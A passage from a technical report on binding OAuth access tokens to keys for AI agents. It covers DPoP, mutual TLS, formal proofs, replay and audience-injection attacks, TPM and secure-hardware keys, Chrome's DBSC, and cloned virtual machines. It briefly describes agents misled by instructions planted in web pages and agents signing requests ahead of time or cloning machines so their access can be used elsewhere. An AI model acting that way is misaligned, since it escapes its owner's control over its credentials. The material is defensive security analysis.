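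The researchers found an attack while trying to prove that this attacker could not reach a user's data. The attacker copies the token and proof from a request and sends them to the resource server over its own connection. Neither DPoP nor FAPI 2.0 required a server to reject a proof it had already accepted. In a second version of the attack, the attacker also blocks the original request. Remembering proof identifiers does not stop this version, because the attacker's copy is the first one the server receives.

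The group responsible for FAPI had leaked server logs in mind, so it now assumes that requests leak only after the server has processed them. This ruled out the version of the attack with the blocked request. To prevent the plain replay, Hosseyni and colleagues proposed nonces that the resource server accepts only once, and they checked in their model that this works.

They also found the Cuckoo's Token attack, which gets around the binding without the attacker having to sign anything. Suppose Anna uses a hosted travel service that signs for all its customers with one key, and a thief has a copy of her token. The thief signs up with the same service and connects an account through an authorization server that the service trusts but the thief controls. That server gives the service Anna's token as if it were the thief's. The service then signs a valid proof, because the token is bound to the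 service's key, and shows Anna's bookings to the thief.

Using a separate key for each authorization server would prevent this attack. The FAPI group made the countermeasures optional because it judged that the attack needs a powerful attacker and conditions that many systems do not meet.

With both problems fixed in their model, Hosseyni and colleagues proved that the attacker cannot obtain an honest user's data through a token bound to an honest client's key. They also proved that the attacker cannot log in as an honest user or trick a user into working in the attacker's account. The results hold for any number of users, clients and servers running at once.

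The proof covers only systems that adopt the fixes, and FAPI 2.0 does not require them. Fett, Tonge and Heenan describe the profile as proved to meet its attacker model, but that claim is too strong for a DPoP server that never requires one-time nonces. Strict tracking of identifiers might work as well now that requests leak only after processing, but the proof does not show this. The proof also leaves out refresh tokens. It is long and written by hand, so mistakes are harder to rule out than in a computer-checked proof.

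For AI agents, the theorem's most important limit is that it covers only honest clients. The model treats a client that the attacker has taken over as part of the attacker, so the theorem doesn't cover tokens bound to that client's key. It is therefore good evidence that DPoP with one-time nonces protects against outside thieves. It gives no assurance about an agent that can be led to sign requests for an attacker, because the model's honest clients never follow instructions planted in a web page.

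The OpenID Foundation's *Formal Security Analysis of FAPI 2.0 Message Signing, DCR, DCM and FAPI-CIBA* reports that the same researchers later proved security properties for several extensions, including Message Signing.

In their master's thesis, *Formalizing and Evaluating mAuth*, Hermenius and Strömbäck Olofsson (2026) used the verification tool Tamarin to analyze mAuth, a login protocol for mobile apps that uses DPoP and binds every token to a key in the phone's secure hardware. They established properties including token binding and resistance to replay. They present these as results about their model, not a guarantee for real deployments, and they exclude phishing, physical attacks on the phone and most weaknesses in its operating system.

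### A proof does not identify the client

A valid proof shows that the sender controls a certain key, but not which program the sender is, since any program can generate a key and make valid proofs with it. Clients that need to identify themselves to the authorization server do so separately, often by signing another JWT with a different key. Fett and colleagues note that DPoP does not cryptographically tie this identification to the proof. The only link between them is that they arrive over the same encrypted connection.

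An attacker who can impersonate the client can therefore get a token bound to the attacker's own key. Hosseyni, Kuesters and Würtele describe a way to do this in *Audience Injection Attacks* (2025). They discovered the problem while analysing another protocol, and it affects several OAuth and OpenID specifications, according to *Updates to Audience Values for ASs* (2025), a draft from the IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards.

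The attack requires a client that uses the same key and client name with two authorization servers, one of them malicious. The malicious server gives the honest server's token address as its own. When the client signs a statement to identify itself, it names that address as the intended recipient but sends the statement to a different address, which the attacker controls. The attacker can then present the statement to the honest server and impersonate the client. If a user then approves what looks like a request from the honest client, the access token goes to the attacker.

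*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) states that DPoP cannot protect against this attack, because the attacker takes the client's place completely. Its preferred remedy is for the client to name the authorization server by its unique identifier instead of its token address. Using a different signing key for each server also works.

Services that run AI agents may meet the conditions more often than most clients. Würtele and colleagues, describing a related attack, point out that such a service can connect to many tools, and that members of the public may contribute some of them, along with their own authorization servers.

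## How do mutual-TLS-bound tokens work, and how do they compare with DPoP?

Mutual TLS ties a token to the encrypted connection that carries it. When the client opens the connection, it proves that it controls a private key, and that proof holds for every request it sends over the connection. With DPoP, the client has to sign each request separately.

Mutual-TLS-bound tokens became an OAuth standard, RFC 8705, in 2020, three years before DPoP did. Web servers and programming tools already supported mutual TLS, so developers could use the standard without waiting for new cryptographic software.

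### What the client signs

When the travel agent opens an ordinary secure connection to the airline, only the airline proves its identity. Its server sends a certificate, which is a signed statement linking a public key to a name, and shows that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the agent also proves its identity to the server in this way. The opening exchange is called the handshake, and in TLS 1.3, the current version, it runs as follows.

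1. The agent sends a new random value and a temporary public key for this connection only.
2. The airline's server replies with its own random value and temporary public key. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. The server asks for a client certificate, sends its own certificate and signs the exchange so far.
4. The agent checks that signature, then sends its own certificate and signature.
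5. The server checks the agent's signature against the public key in the agent's certificate. Once both sides have confirmed that they saw the same messages, the agent sends its first request, which contains the token.

The agent signs a hash of all the earlier handshake messages and a fixed label that marks the signature as a client's. Those messages include the server's new random value, so the agent can't prepare the signature in advance. DPoP prevents signing in advance only if the server requires a nonce. The messages also include the server's certificate, so a fake airline site can't forward the agent's signature to the real airline.

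The signature doesn't cover the token or any part of a request, because the agent hasn't sent them yet. The connection's secret keys protect the requests instead. An outsider without those keys can't read, change or add requests.

TLS also lets a client resume an earlier connection using a secret kept from that connection, for up to seven days in TLS 1.3. The client doesn't sign anything when it resumes, and the server may carry over the client's certificate from the original handshake. In that case, an agent could send the resumption secret and its token to another machine, which could connect without the private key. A server can prevent this by turning off resumption for these connections, or limit it by making the secrets expire quickly.

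### The certificate hash in the token

To get a bound token, the travel agent opens a mutual-TLS connection to the authorization server and exchanges the temporary login code over it. The authorization server hashes the agent's certificate and puts the result in the token's "cnf" claim:

```
"cnf": { "x5t#S256": "A4DtL2JmUMhAsvJj5tKyn64SqzmuXbMrJa0n761y5v0" }
```

"x5t" stands for the thumbprint of an X.509 certificate, the usual kind, and "S256" for the hash function SHA-256. The value is from an example by Campbell and colleagues.

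The agent must use the same certificate when it connects to the API. The API gets the certificate the client used from its TLS software, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the token. If the hashes differ, the API must reject the request with the error "invalid_token".

This hash covers the whole certificate, including its name and dates, so a new certificate for the same key has a different hash. A DPoP thumbprint, by contrast, depends only on the public key.

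A certificate-bound token is also sent under the same "Bearer" label as an ordinary token, whereas DPoP has its own label, so the client may not notice that a token is unbound. If the client mistakenly requests a token over a connection without mutual TLS, Campbell and colleagues let the authorization server either return an error or issue an unbound token.

### A stolen token on another machine

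If a thief finds the travel agent's token in a log and tries it from a rented server without presenting a certificate, the airline's API either ends the handshake or rejects the request, because it has no certificate to compare with the hash in the token.

The thief can easily make a certificate and complete the handshake with it, since the thief holds its private key and the API doesn't need to check who issued it. But the certificate's hash doesn't match the one in the token, so the API rejects the request.

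Copying the agent's certificate doesn't help the thief either. Certificates aren't secret, and before TLS 1.3 clients sent them unencrypted, so the thief might well have a copy. The hash would match, but the thief can't sign the handshake without the agent's private key. Replaying a signature from an earlier handshake fails because the server chooses a new random value for each handshake.

All of this assumes that the thief has no copy of the private key.

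### Binding a token without identifying the client

The same certificate can both identify the client to the authorization server, in place of a password, and bind a token. Campbell and colleagues treat these as separate mechanisms, and a service can use either alone.

To identify a client, the authorization server must know which certificate to expect. In one method, a certificate authority the server trusts issues the certificate, and the server checks it for the client's registered name. The client can then renew its certificate without telling the server, as long as the name stays the same. However, another trusted authority might issue an attacker a certificate with that name, so Campbell and colleagues advise trusting only a few authorities. In the other method, the client creates and signs its own certificate and registers it in advance.

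A public client has no credentials, but each installation can make a self-signed certificate and use it with both the authorization server and the airline's API. The authorization server accepts the certificate without checking who issued it. Like a DPoP proof, the certificate doesn't show which program sent it. Campbell and colleagues recommend that the authorization server bind a public client's refresh token to the certificate as well.

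An attacker who persuades the traveller to approve a new login can therefore get a token bound to the attacker's own certificate, just as with DPoP. The Cuckoo's Token attack can still work against a hosted service that uses one certificate for all its customers.

### Asking for a certificate before seeing the token

A server has to ask for the client's certificate during the handshake, before it receives the token, so it can't check whether the token is bound before deciding whether to ask. Some versions of TLS allow a server to ask later, but Campbell and colleagues don't provide for that.

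The server can instead ask every client for a certificate and let those without one continue. Many web browsers respond by asking the user to choose a certificate, which is awkward if people use the same address, as the traveller does to reach the authorization server's login page. An authorization server can avoid this by publishing a second set of addresses for programs that use mutual TLS, and a resource server can put its protected functions on a separate address or port.

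### Proxies that end the connection

At many large services, the client's TLS connection ends at a proxy or load balancer, which distributes requests among the machines that run the API. Those machines don't take part in the TLS handshake, so the proxy has to identify the client's certificate to them. Campbell and colleagues didn't specify how, but RFC 9440, published in 2023, describes a "Client-Cert" header that a proxy can use to pass on the certificate.

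This arrangement is safe only if the proxy is configured correctly. The proxy must delete any "Client-Cert" header that arrives from outside. If it doesn't, a thief with the travel agent's token and a copy of its certificate can put the certificate in the header, and the API will find that the hash matches even though the thief never used the private key. The machines must also refuse connections that bypass the proxy.

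Proxies on the agent's side can also interfere with mutual TLS. Some companies decrypt outgoing traffic at a proxy to inspect it, so the agent's connection ends at the proxy, which opens another to the server. The proxy can't complete mutual TLS as the agent because it lacks the agent's private key, so the company has to exempt the connection from inspection or give the proxy its own key.

A DPoP proof can pass through both kinds of proxy because it travels in a header. An API behind a proxy still needs to know the public address that the client signed. Otherwise, it may reject valid proofs because that address differs from its internal one.

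### Renewing a certificate

When a client starts using a new certificate, its existing tokens no longer match the certificate it presents. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the client treat them as expired, get a new access token with its refresh token and repeat the request. If the travel agent changes its certificate at 12:30 p.m., it needs a new token then, even if the old one is valid until 1 p.m. It can avoid failed requests by keeping the old certificate until it has the new token.

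For a public client, the refresh token may also be bound to the old certificate. The standard leaves the details of that binding to the authorization server, so the traveller might have to log in again. A long-lived certificate reduces the problem. The self-signed example from Campbell and colleagues is valid for about three and a half years.

Changing the certificate doesn't revoke the old tokens. Someone with copies of an old token, its certificate and the private key could still use the token until it expires, unless the API checks the certificate's expiry date or the authorization server revokes the token.

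### Why Token Binding was abandoned

Token Binding was an earlier attempt to get the benefits of mutual TLS without certificates. The browser generated a key pair for each website and signed a value derived from the TLS connection. The site could then bind its cookies and tokens to that key, and the user never had to choose a certificate.

Token Binding needed changes to browsers, TLS software, web servers and proxies, and few of their makers supported it. The IETF published the core standards in 2018, but Google removed it from Chrome the same year. In 2020, Campbell and colleagues wrote that an OAuth version was infeasible until support improved. They expected services to eventually use it alongside mutual TLS, but this did not become common.

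DPoP also uses bare keys that the client generates, but it puts the signature in an ordinary HTTP header, so it doesn't need new TLS features. Fett and colleagues argued that web applications needed another method because Token Binding lacked support and client certificates gave users a poor experience in browsers.

### Mutual TLS and DPoP compared

| | Mutual TLS | DPoP |
|---|---|---|
| What the client signs | A hash of the handshake messages | A statement containing the request's method and address, the time and a hash of the token |
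| How often it signs | Once for each full handshake | Once for each request |
| Protection of the message body | Encryption protects it until the connection ends, but the client doesn't sign it | The same |
| Protection against replay | Every handshake needs a new signature, and a request copied to another connection fails | A short time limit, plus identifier tracking and nonces if the server uses them |
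| Signing in advance | Impossible | Possible unless the server requires nonces |
| Proxies | A proxy that ends the connection must pass on the certificate | The proof passes through in a header |
| Web browsers | Awkward, because the user may have to choose a certificate | Works from a web page's own code |
| Cost per call | Almost nothing extra once the connection is open | A signature, a check and a proof of 500 characters or more |
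| What a thief gains by copying a software key and the token | Full use from any machine | Full use from any machine |

The difference in overhead between mutual TLS and DPoP depends on how an agent uses its connections. If the travel agent makes 1,000 requests over one connection, mutual TLS takes one client signature, while DPoP takes 1,000 and sends at least half a megabyte of proofs. If the agent opens a new connection for every request, mutual TLS takes 1,000 signatures too. For most agents, the overhead of either method is small compared with the work of running the AI model.

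Mutual TLS protects better than DPoP without nonces against an agent that wants to use its access from another machine. The agent can't give a rented server signatures to use later, so the server has to get a new signature from the agent process for every full handshake. With either method, the agent can still forward requests for another machine while the agent is running. Mutual TLS may make this easier because one signature can cover a long series of requests.

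The gap in message protection matters most behind a proxy. Once the proxy decrypts a booking request, the API can't use the client's signature to check whether the flight or price changed after leaving the proxy. Neither method would let the airline prove later that the agent had signed those details.

Mutual TLS therefore suits organizations that manage both ends of a connection, such as a company whose agents call its own systems. DPoP is usually easier for an agent that people install themselves and connect to many outside services, because those services may sit behind proxies that their developers don't control.

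### Published requirements for agents and other programs

FAPI 2.0, which became final in 2025, is the strictest published profile relevant here. It requires key-bound access tokens and lets services choose between mutual TLS and DPoP. An agent has to follow FAPI 2.0 only when connecting to a service that uses it.

The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use for their tools, does not require key-bound tokens. Its current specification, *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, has clients send access tokens in the "Bearer" header and lists neither RFC 8705 nor DPoP among its underlying standards. It cites a draft of OAuth 2.1, but that draft only recommends key-bound tokens.

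A tool server could in principle use certificate-bound tokens without changing that header, but the client would need some way to learn that it must present a certificate. DPoP needs a different header, so the protocol has to define how clients and servers use it.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have made it a priority to finalize the protocol's DPoP specification and get it widely adopted. Their roadmap, updated on 16 November 2026, lists both as goals for a new working group on agent identity, which was still forming (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Their stated reason is that existing tool servers depend on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, while more of the programs calling them are cloud agents that run without the user present.

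The next release of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027, after the maintainers dropped an earlier target of December 2026. Work meant for that release has to be finished by mid-January 2027. DPoP isn't guaranteed to be included, and the roadmap describes its plans as current thinking, not firm commitments. DPoP could also be released separately as an optional authorization extension, since these have their own schedules.

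Mutual TLS has a less certain place in these plans. The Model Context Protocol's authorization group leaves it to the group that works on transport, the part of the protocol that carries messages. The November roadmap doesn't list it among that group's priorities.

### Working-group drafts for workloads and agents

IETF standards usually begin as individual drafts, which anyone can submit. A working group may adopt and revise a draft, but the draft becomes an RFC only after further review. Developers can build on a draft before or after adoption, though its details may change.

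The IETF's WIMSE group is writing standards for identifying workloads, which are running programs such as cloud services and AI agents. A working-group draft from June, *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), defines a token and a certificate that an identity server issues to each workload. Each credential names exactly one workload, which typically replaces it within hours.

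The certificate is meant mainly for TLS connections, and the token is for systems where TLS doesn't run all the way between the two workloads, for example because a proxy ends it. The token contains the workload's full public key in a "cnf" claim, and the workload must prove that it holds the private key whenever it presents the token. Other documents define how the workload proves this. The draft forbids using the token as a bearer token and gives it its own header.

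This is stricter than ordinary OAuth, where binding is optional, but the token identifies the program rather than recording what a traveller has allowed it to do. A service might therefore need both this token and an access token. Sending a key-bound identity token alongside an unbound access token doesn't bind the access token.

During a changeover, a service may still accept older bearer identity tokens. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues warn that the service has to decide which kind to use before it knows who is calling, so it should recheck that decision once it does. Otherwise, a thief with a stolen bearer token might pose as a workload that already supports the safer kind. The service can prevent this by refusing bearer tokens for any workload that has made the change.

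AIMS (Agent Identity Management System) is the draft that deals most directly with AI agents. Its July version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), combines existing WIMSE and OAuth standards into recommended practice for agents without defining a new protocol. Its six authors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a vendor's account of the March version, the draft called for key-bound credentials and described fixed API keys as an antipattern.

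When *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveyed the field in April, AIMS was still an individual draft with unfinished security sections. The WIMSE group has since adopted it, and the IETF's record for the original draft, updated on 9 September, lists a working-group draft as its replacement. The July version was meant to be informational, so even if it becomes an RFC, it might offer advice instead of binding rules.

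Otsuka and colleagues rated WIMSE-style workload credentials as the most mature way to identify agents. They also noted that such a credential can prove that a trusted process is connecting but can't guarantee what the process will do next.

### Proposals before the OAuth group in autumn 2026

In the autumn, the OAuth working group discussed whether clients should sign more of each request. At a 14 September meeting described in Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026), it considered an individual draft that uses HTTP Message Signatures, an existing IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Flanagan stresses that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard.

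*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, draft of 28 July 2026) requires the client to sign the method, the token and the complete address, including the query, which DPoP leaves out. If the request has a body, the client should also sign a hash of it, and the server must check any hash that is present. A service that requires the signed hash could detect a change to the flight or price in a booking, even behind a proxy.

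The proposal also requires the server to reject a signature it has already received within the time limit, a check that is optional in DPoP. But the client chooses the random value that the server uses to recognise repeats. Under the draft, clients are supposed to date each signature within seconds of making it, but the server only has to check that the date isn't too far in the past. An agent could therefore still sign requests with future dates and send them to another machine to use later.

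Signing the body would limit what that machine could do. If the server requires a signed body, the agent has to choose the passenger, flight and every other detail in advance, and each request works only once. Requiring a server-issued nonce would close the gap more fully.

The draft is far from finished. Its security section is still marked incomplete, and Richer and colleagues say they want to give developers clear guidance on when to choose this method, DPoP, mutual TLS or bearer tokens.

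Ambekar's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (2026), another individual draft from July, instead binds access and refresh tokens to the client's key as a single envelope. The IETF (2026) lists both proposals among the presentations for the OAuth group's July meeting.

A smaller proposal for DPoP itself is Smith's *OAuth Authorization Server Metadata Parameter for Requiring DPoP*, which suggests a setting that lets an authorization server announce that it always requires DPoP and issues only DPoP-bound access tokens. A client could read the setting before requesting a token, and would then know something was wrong if it received a bearer token. The group began considering adoption on 3 December, with an email by Shekh-Yusef (2026), *Cal for adoption*, so this too is still an individual draft.

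## What changes when hardware holds the key?

With DPoP or mutual TLS, a thief who copies both the token and the private key can use the token from any machine. Secure hardware creates the private key and signs with it on request, without releasing it. A thief then has to get signatures from the machine that contains the hardware.

### How software keys leak

Many programs keep their private key in a file and load it into memory to sign. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025), a study of key storage in Android apps, describes how an attacker with full control of the operating system can read such a key from memory while an app uses it. The key can stay in memory until the app stops, and phone apps often run for a long time.

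An AI agent may need much less than full control to read a key stored in a file. If the travel agent's program can open its own key file, a command that the AI model runs in the same process can usually open it too. Encrypting the file only moves the problem to the decryption key, which the program also has to keep somewhere. Similarly, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) says that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from copying browser cookies on any operating system.

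### Signing inside a TPM

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor found in most recent PCs. It can be a separate chip, a unit inside the main processor's package, or protected firmware. The travel agent could use one as follows.

1. The agent asks the TPM to create a signing key.
2. The TPM generates the key pair internally. It returns the public key and an encrypted copy of the private key, which only that TPM can decrypt.
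3. The agent saves the encrypted copy on disk and registers the public key with the authorization server in the usual way.
4. To make a DPoP proof, the agent gives the TPM the encrypted copy and a hash of the proof. The TPM decrypts the key internally, signs the hash and returns the signature.

A thief who copies the agent's files gets an encrypted key that no other TPM can load.

This protection depends on how the program created the key. Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) needed private keys for *TPMScan*, their study of 78 versions of TPM firmware, so they created keys with a setting that permits copying and had the TPM export them unencrypted. An agent that creates its own key could do the same and keep a copy. The authorization server would need attestation, which is signed evidence of where a key is kept, to detect this.

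A private key can also leak through its signatures. ES256, the method in the earlier DPoP example, uses a new secret random number for every signature. If *d* is the private key, *k* the secret number, *h* the hash of the message and *n* a fixed public number, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

```
s = (h + r·d) / k   (mod n)
```

Anyone with the message and the signature knows everything here except *d* and *k*, so learning *k* reveals the private key. Knowing a few bits of *k* for each of many signatures can be enough. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) showed that one manufacturer's chips took longer to sign when *k* was longer, which let an attacker recover keys by timing signatures. Svenda and colleagues later found that for some older Intel firmware, nine signatures were enough to compute the private key without timing measurements. A firmware update doesn't help if someone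 has already collected signatures made with the old version.

Such flaws matter for DPoP because the client sends a signature with every request. If a flaw affects the method the client uses, anyone who can read a server's logs might collect enough proofs to compute the key. These attacks work only on particular versions, though, and copying a key file is far easier.

### Phones, laptops and cloud key services

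Phones usually have a trusted execution environment, an isolated mode of the main processor with its own small operating system. An Android app names the key it wants to use, and the isolated system signs with it. Some phones also have a secure element, a separate processor with its own memory, so other programs can't as easily attack it through shared hardware. Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of iPhones and 45% of Android devices had some form of secure element in 2023. Macs have a similar component, the Secure Enclave.

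Many developers don't use this hardware. Blessing and colleagues collected data on 490,119 free Android apps with at least 10,000 downloads. Among apps whose developers said they collected sensitive data, 56.3% didn't use Android's hardware-backed key storage, and only 5.03% used the secure element. Even these figures may overstate the protection, because the study counted an app as using a feature if its code referred to that feature once, regardless of what the app protected with it. About 95% of the calls that set up keys were in other companies' libraries, so some developers may not have known about them.

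Binding tokens requires signing keys, which were even rarer. Among the calls where the researchers could tell what a key was for, 92% were for encryption and decryption only, and under 6% were for signing or a related way of checking messages.

The researchers asked 10,000 developers why they had avoided the hardware, but only 42 answered. Fourteen mentioned old code or compatibility with older phones, and three mentioned speed. Forty-two answers are too few to explain the pattern. The study did not directly examine AI agents, but it shows that developers often don't use secure hardware even when almost every device has it.

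By default, Android creates a software key if a phone lacks suitable hardware, and it doesn't report an error. This can mislead developers into assuming the key is in hardware, so an app that requires a hardware key has to check which kind it received.

Servers often keep keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device. Cloud companies rent access to HSMs as key services. The agent sends a hash over the network, and the service checks the agent's permission, signs the hash and returns the signature. The private key is not on the agent's machine, but the agent needs another credential to call the service. If that credential works from anywhere, a thief who copies it can also get signatures from anywhere until the owner revokes it.

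### Browser keys that only software protects

Web browsers offer something that sounds similar. Through Web Crypto, the browser's built-in cryptography interface, a web page can create a "non-extractable" private key. The page's code can sign with the key but cannot read it.

This stops a malicious script in the page from sending the key away. It doesn't stop malware on the computer, because the browser keeps the key in ordinary memory and files. An agent that can read the browser's files may be able to copy the key as well.

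### Device Bound Session Credentials

Google's Chrome browser now uses hardware keys to protect website logins. This is probably the largest deployment of key binding on the web. *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a first working draft from the web standards organization W3C, describes the system, known as DBSC. It protects session cookies, which OAuth's binding methods don't cover. Agents that operate a browser also rely on these cookies.

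Suppose the travel agent's owner logs in to the airline's website in Chrome.

1. The website's reply to the login offers to bind the session and gives an address for registration.
2. Chrome creates a new key pair in the computer's secure hardware. It signs a statement containing the public key and sends this to the registration address.
3. The website stores the public key with the session and returns a short-lived cookie. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, a guide for web developers, uses a lifetime of ten minutes.
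4. Chrome sends the cookie with each request, as it would any other. When the cookie has expired, Chrome holds back the next request and contacts the website's refresh address.
5. The website refuses and sends a challenge, a value that works like a DPoP nonce.
6. Chrome has the hardware sign the challenge and tries again. The website checks the signature against the stored public key and returns a new cookie, and Chrome releases the request it was holding.

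Each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to recognise the same device across sessions.

Between refreshes, the cookie is still a bearer token. If malware copies it two minutes after a refresh, the thief can use it from another machine for the remaining eight minutes. At one request per second, the thief could send 480 requests to any part of the website that accepts the cookie. A stolen DPoP token, by contrast, is never usable on its own. Malware that stays on the machine can keep a DBSC session going by having the hardware sign once every ten minutes.

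DBSC leaves this gap so that websites can adopt it more easily. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* argues that collecting signatures for arbitrary requests could take too much work on a large website whose parts belong to different teams. With DBSC, the website changes its login and adds two addresses, while the rest of the site keeps checking cookies. The explainer also says that hardware signatures are slow.

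The W3C group that reviews the design of new web features would have preferred simpler building blocks that websites could combine themselves. Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026) is the notice of Chrome's plan to release DBSC. In the discussion under it, a member of the W3C group predicted that the chosen design would be easier for Google's current partners to adopt but harder to adapt later. Rubery, a Chrome developer, replied that a website could build much the same thing from hardware-backed Web Crypto keys, which don't exist yet, but would have to intercept all of its network requests.

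### How far DBSC has spread, and whether it works

DBSC reached ordinary Chrome users on Windows in early 2026. Google's announcements give different version numbers for the release, 145 and 146. DBSC has been on by default since 28 May for Google's business customers and people with personal Google accounts, and administrators can't switch it off, according to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Google has since been adding it to Chrome for Macs in stages.

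No other browser supported DBSC by about September, according to Helme's *Introducing dbsc.dev*. If a browser doesn't support DBSC, a website can't bind the session and normally uses ordinary cookies instead. This currently applies to agents that run Chrome on Linux, as many cloud-hosted agents do.

Google's only published result is a "significant reduction" in session theft for sessions protected by DBSC. Ackerman and colleagues give no figure and don't explain how Google measured thefts or what it compared. The claim is plausible, because a cookie that expires within minutes is hard to sell. But it covers only protected sessions, so thieves might have turned to unprotected ones. Google could produce better evidence from its Mac release, which had a control group with the feature switched off. Helme found that his own browser was in that group, as he reports in *Device Bound Session Credentials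 lands in Chrome on macOS*.

The clearest public figure from outside Google comes from Report URI, a website security monitoring company that began offering DBSC at every login on 1 September 2026. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) reported that 67.7% of the company's active sessions were bound later that month. This figure reflects how many users had a suitable browser and device, and doesn't measure how many thefts DBSC prevented. Helme also notes that most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so the share may differ on other websites.

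Binding can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did at Report URI. In one case, a user's browser loaded the account page while it was registering its key. The server saved the old version of the session over the new one, which erased the record of the key. It then treated the session as one from a browser without DBSC and accepted the cookie alone. Helme writes that nothing appeared in the error log and the audit trail showed successful registrations.

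Another bug logged out legitimate users. In one recorded case, a refresh took 1,235 milliseconds, and the browser sent another request with the old cookie 205 milliseconds after the refresh began. The server treated the old cookie as stolen and ended the session. Report URI now also accepts the previous cookie until it expires.

Websites can also weaken the protection on purpose. Rubery suggests keeping a second, long-lived cookie for when the hardware is busy or the refresh address is down, and requiring the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations. A thief with the long-lived cookie can still do anything the website allows without the short-lived one.

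### What a hardware signature costs

A modern processor can sign with a software key in well under a millisecond. Secure hardware is much slower, which matters when an agent uses DPoP because it has to sign every request.

Google measured TPMs on Chrome users' computers. According to W3C's explainer, the median signature took 200 milliseconds, and 5% took 600 milliseconds or more. About one operation in 100,000 failed. Svenda and colleagues found that median times ranged from about 10 milliseconds to several tenths of a second, depending on the TPM's firmware. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on proving where a cloud machine runs, timed physical and virtual TPMs. Its figures include the running time of the command-line tools that made each request, so a well-written program might be faster.

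| Where the key is | Typical time per signature | 1,000 signatures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment of a Pixel 8 phone (Blessing and colleagues) | 0.02 s | 20 seconds |
| Secure element of the same phone (Blessing and colleagues) | 0.15 s | 2.5 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM (*TPM-FAIL*) | 0.13 s | just over 2 minutes |
| TPMs of Chrome users (W3C) | 0.2 s | over 3 minutes |
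| Physical TPM in a server (*Proof of Cloud*) | about 0.4 s | nearly 7 minutes |
| Virtual TPM (*Proof of Cloud*) | about 0.15 s | 2.5 minutes |

The phone figures are for messages of about 10 kilobytes, about twenty times the size of a DPoP proof, so signing a proof may be faster. A cloud key service adds a network round trip to every signature. If each call took 30 milliseconds, 1,000 signatures in a row would take 30 seconds. Cloud companies also usually charge for each signature and limit how many a customer can request per second.

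An extra 0.2 seconds per request hardly matters when an agent thinks for several seconds before each one, but the delay adds up when the agent writes a script to make the requests. A script that fetches 10,000 flight records one at a time would spend over half an hour waiting for signatures from a typical TPM.

Running requests in parallel doesn't help, because a TPM does one operation at a time and every program on the machine shares it. At 0.2 seconds per signature, it can make five a second, so ten agents on one computer couldn't each sign a request every second. In *Cluttering the TPM and potential denial of service*, an online discussion among people working on DBSC, one developer warned that about 100 sessions in use at once would fully occupy a TPM. That seems too pessimistic for ten-minute cookies, since 100 refreshes would take only about 20 seconds of every ten minutes, but it is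 a realistic concern for an agent that signs every request.

An agent can avoid most of the delay by using the hardware less often. With mutual TLS, it signs only once per full handshake. With DPoP, an agent with its own credentials at the authorization server could keep the key for those credentials in hardware and sign its requests with a software key. A thief who copied the software key and the access token could use them until the token expired, perhaps an hour later, but couldn't get a new token without the hardware. Like DBSC, this accepts a limited period of exposure in exchange for speed.

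### Containers and virtual machines

Many agents don't run directly on a physical computer. Some run in a container, which is a set of programs that the operating system keeps apart from others on the same machine. A container has no TPM of its own. The owner can give it access to the machine's TPM, but the container then shares that TPM with everything else that uses it. If the owner instead puts a software key into the image from which containers start, every container started from that image has a copy of the key.

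A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer but runs as software on a physical one, and its TPM is often software too. VMware's *vSphere Virtual TPM (vTPM) Questions & Answers* explains that the company's virtual TPMs don't use the physical computer's TPM. As with a chip, programs inside the virtual machine can't read the keys out, so a virtual TPM still protects against malware or a misled agent that can only read files there. But the software that runs the virtual machine stores the keys outside it, and whoever controls that software may be able to copy them.

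Whether a copy of the machine includes the keys depends on the product. VMware stores the virtual TPM's contents in one of the virtual machine's files, which is encrypted, and a complete backup has to include that file. When administrators clone a machine in VMware's vSphere 8, they can copy the virtual TPM or replace it with a blank one. Copying is the default and gives the clone access to all the stored secrets, according to *Changing the default vTPM provisioning policy for cloning or deploying virtual machines* by Broadcom, which owns VMware. If the travel agent runs on a machine that is cloned this way, the clone can sign with the same key, and the airline can't tell the two apart.

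VMware's "instant clone" feature duplicates a running machine along with its memory. Broadcom's *Instant clone operation via vSphere API fails for a virtual machine* explains that the feature doesn't work on machines with a virtual TPM, because VMware encrypts them.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, handles disk copies differently. Its virtual TPM, NitroTPM, can also create keys and sign with them, but AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* states that neither disk snapshots nor exported machine images include its contents. A snapshot of the travel agent's disk would include a software key stored in a file. If the agent had saved an encrypted copy of a NitroTPM key there, the snapshot would include that too, but the NitroTPM on a new machine couldn't decrypt it.

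*Proof of Cloud* describes the same danger for the keys that virtual machines use to prove their identity. If a host copies a snapshot that contains such a key, two machines share one identity. The paper calls this a theoretical hazard and recommends that the cloud provider check each new machine's key against a list of existing keys. An outside service such as the airline has no such list, but it could notice one key being used from two places at once.

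An agent running inside a virtual machine normally can't clone that machine, but an agent that manages its owner's servers might have permission to do so. By cloning the machine, it could copy a virtual TPM's key without reading it. To keep the key on one machine, the owner has to withhold the cloning permission or use a product that leaves the keys out of copies.

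## Does the binding hold when the agent controls the process that uses the key?

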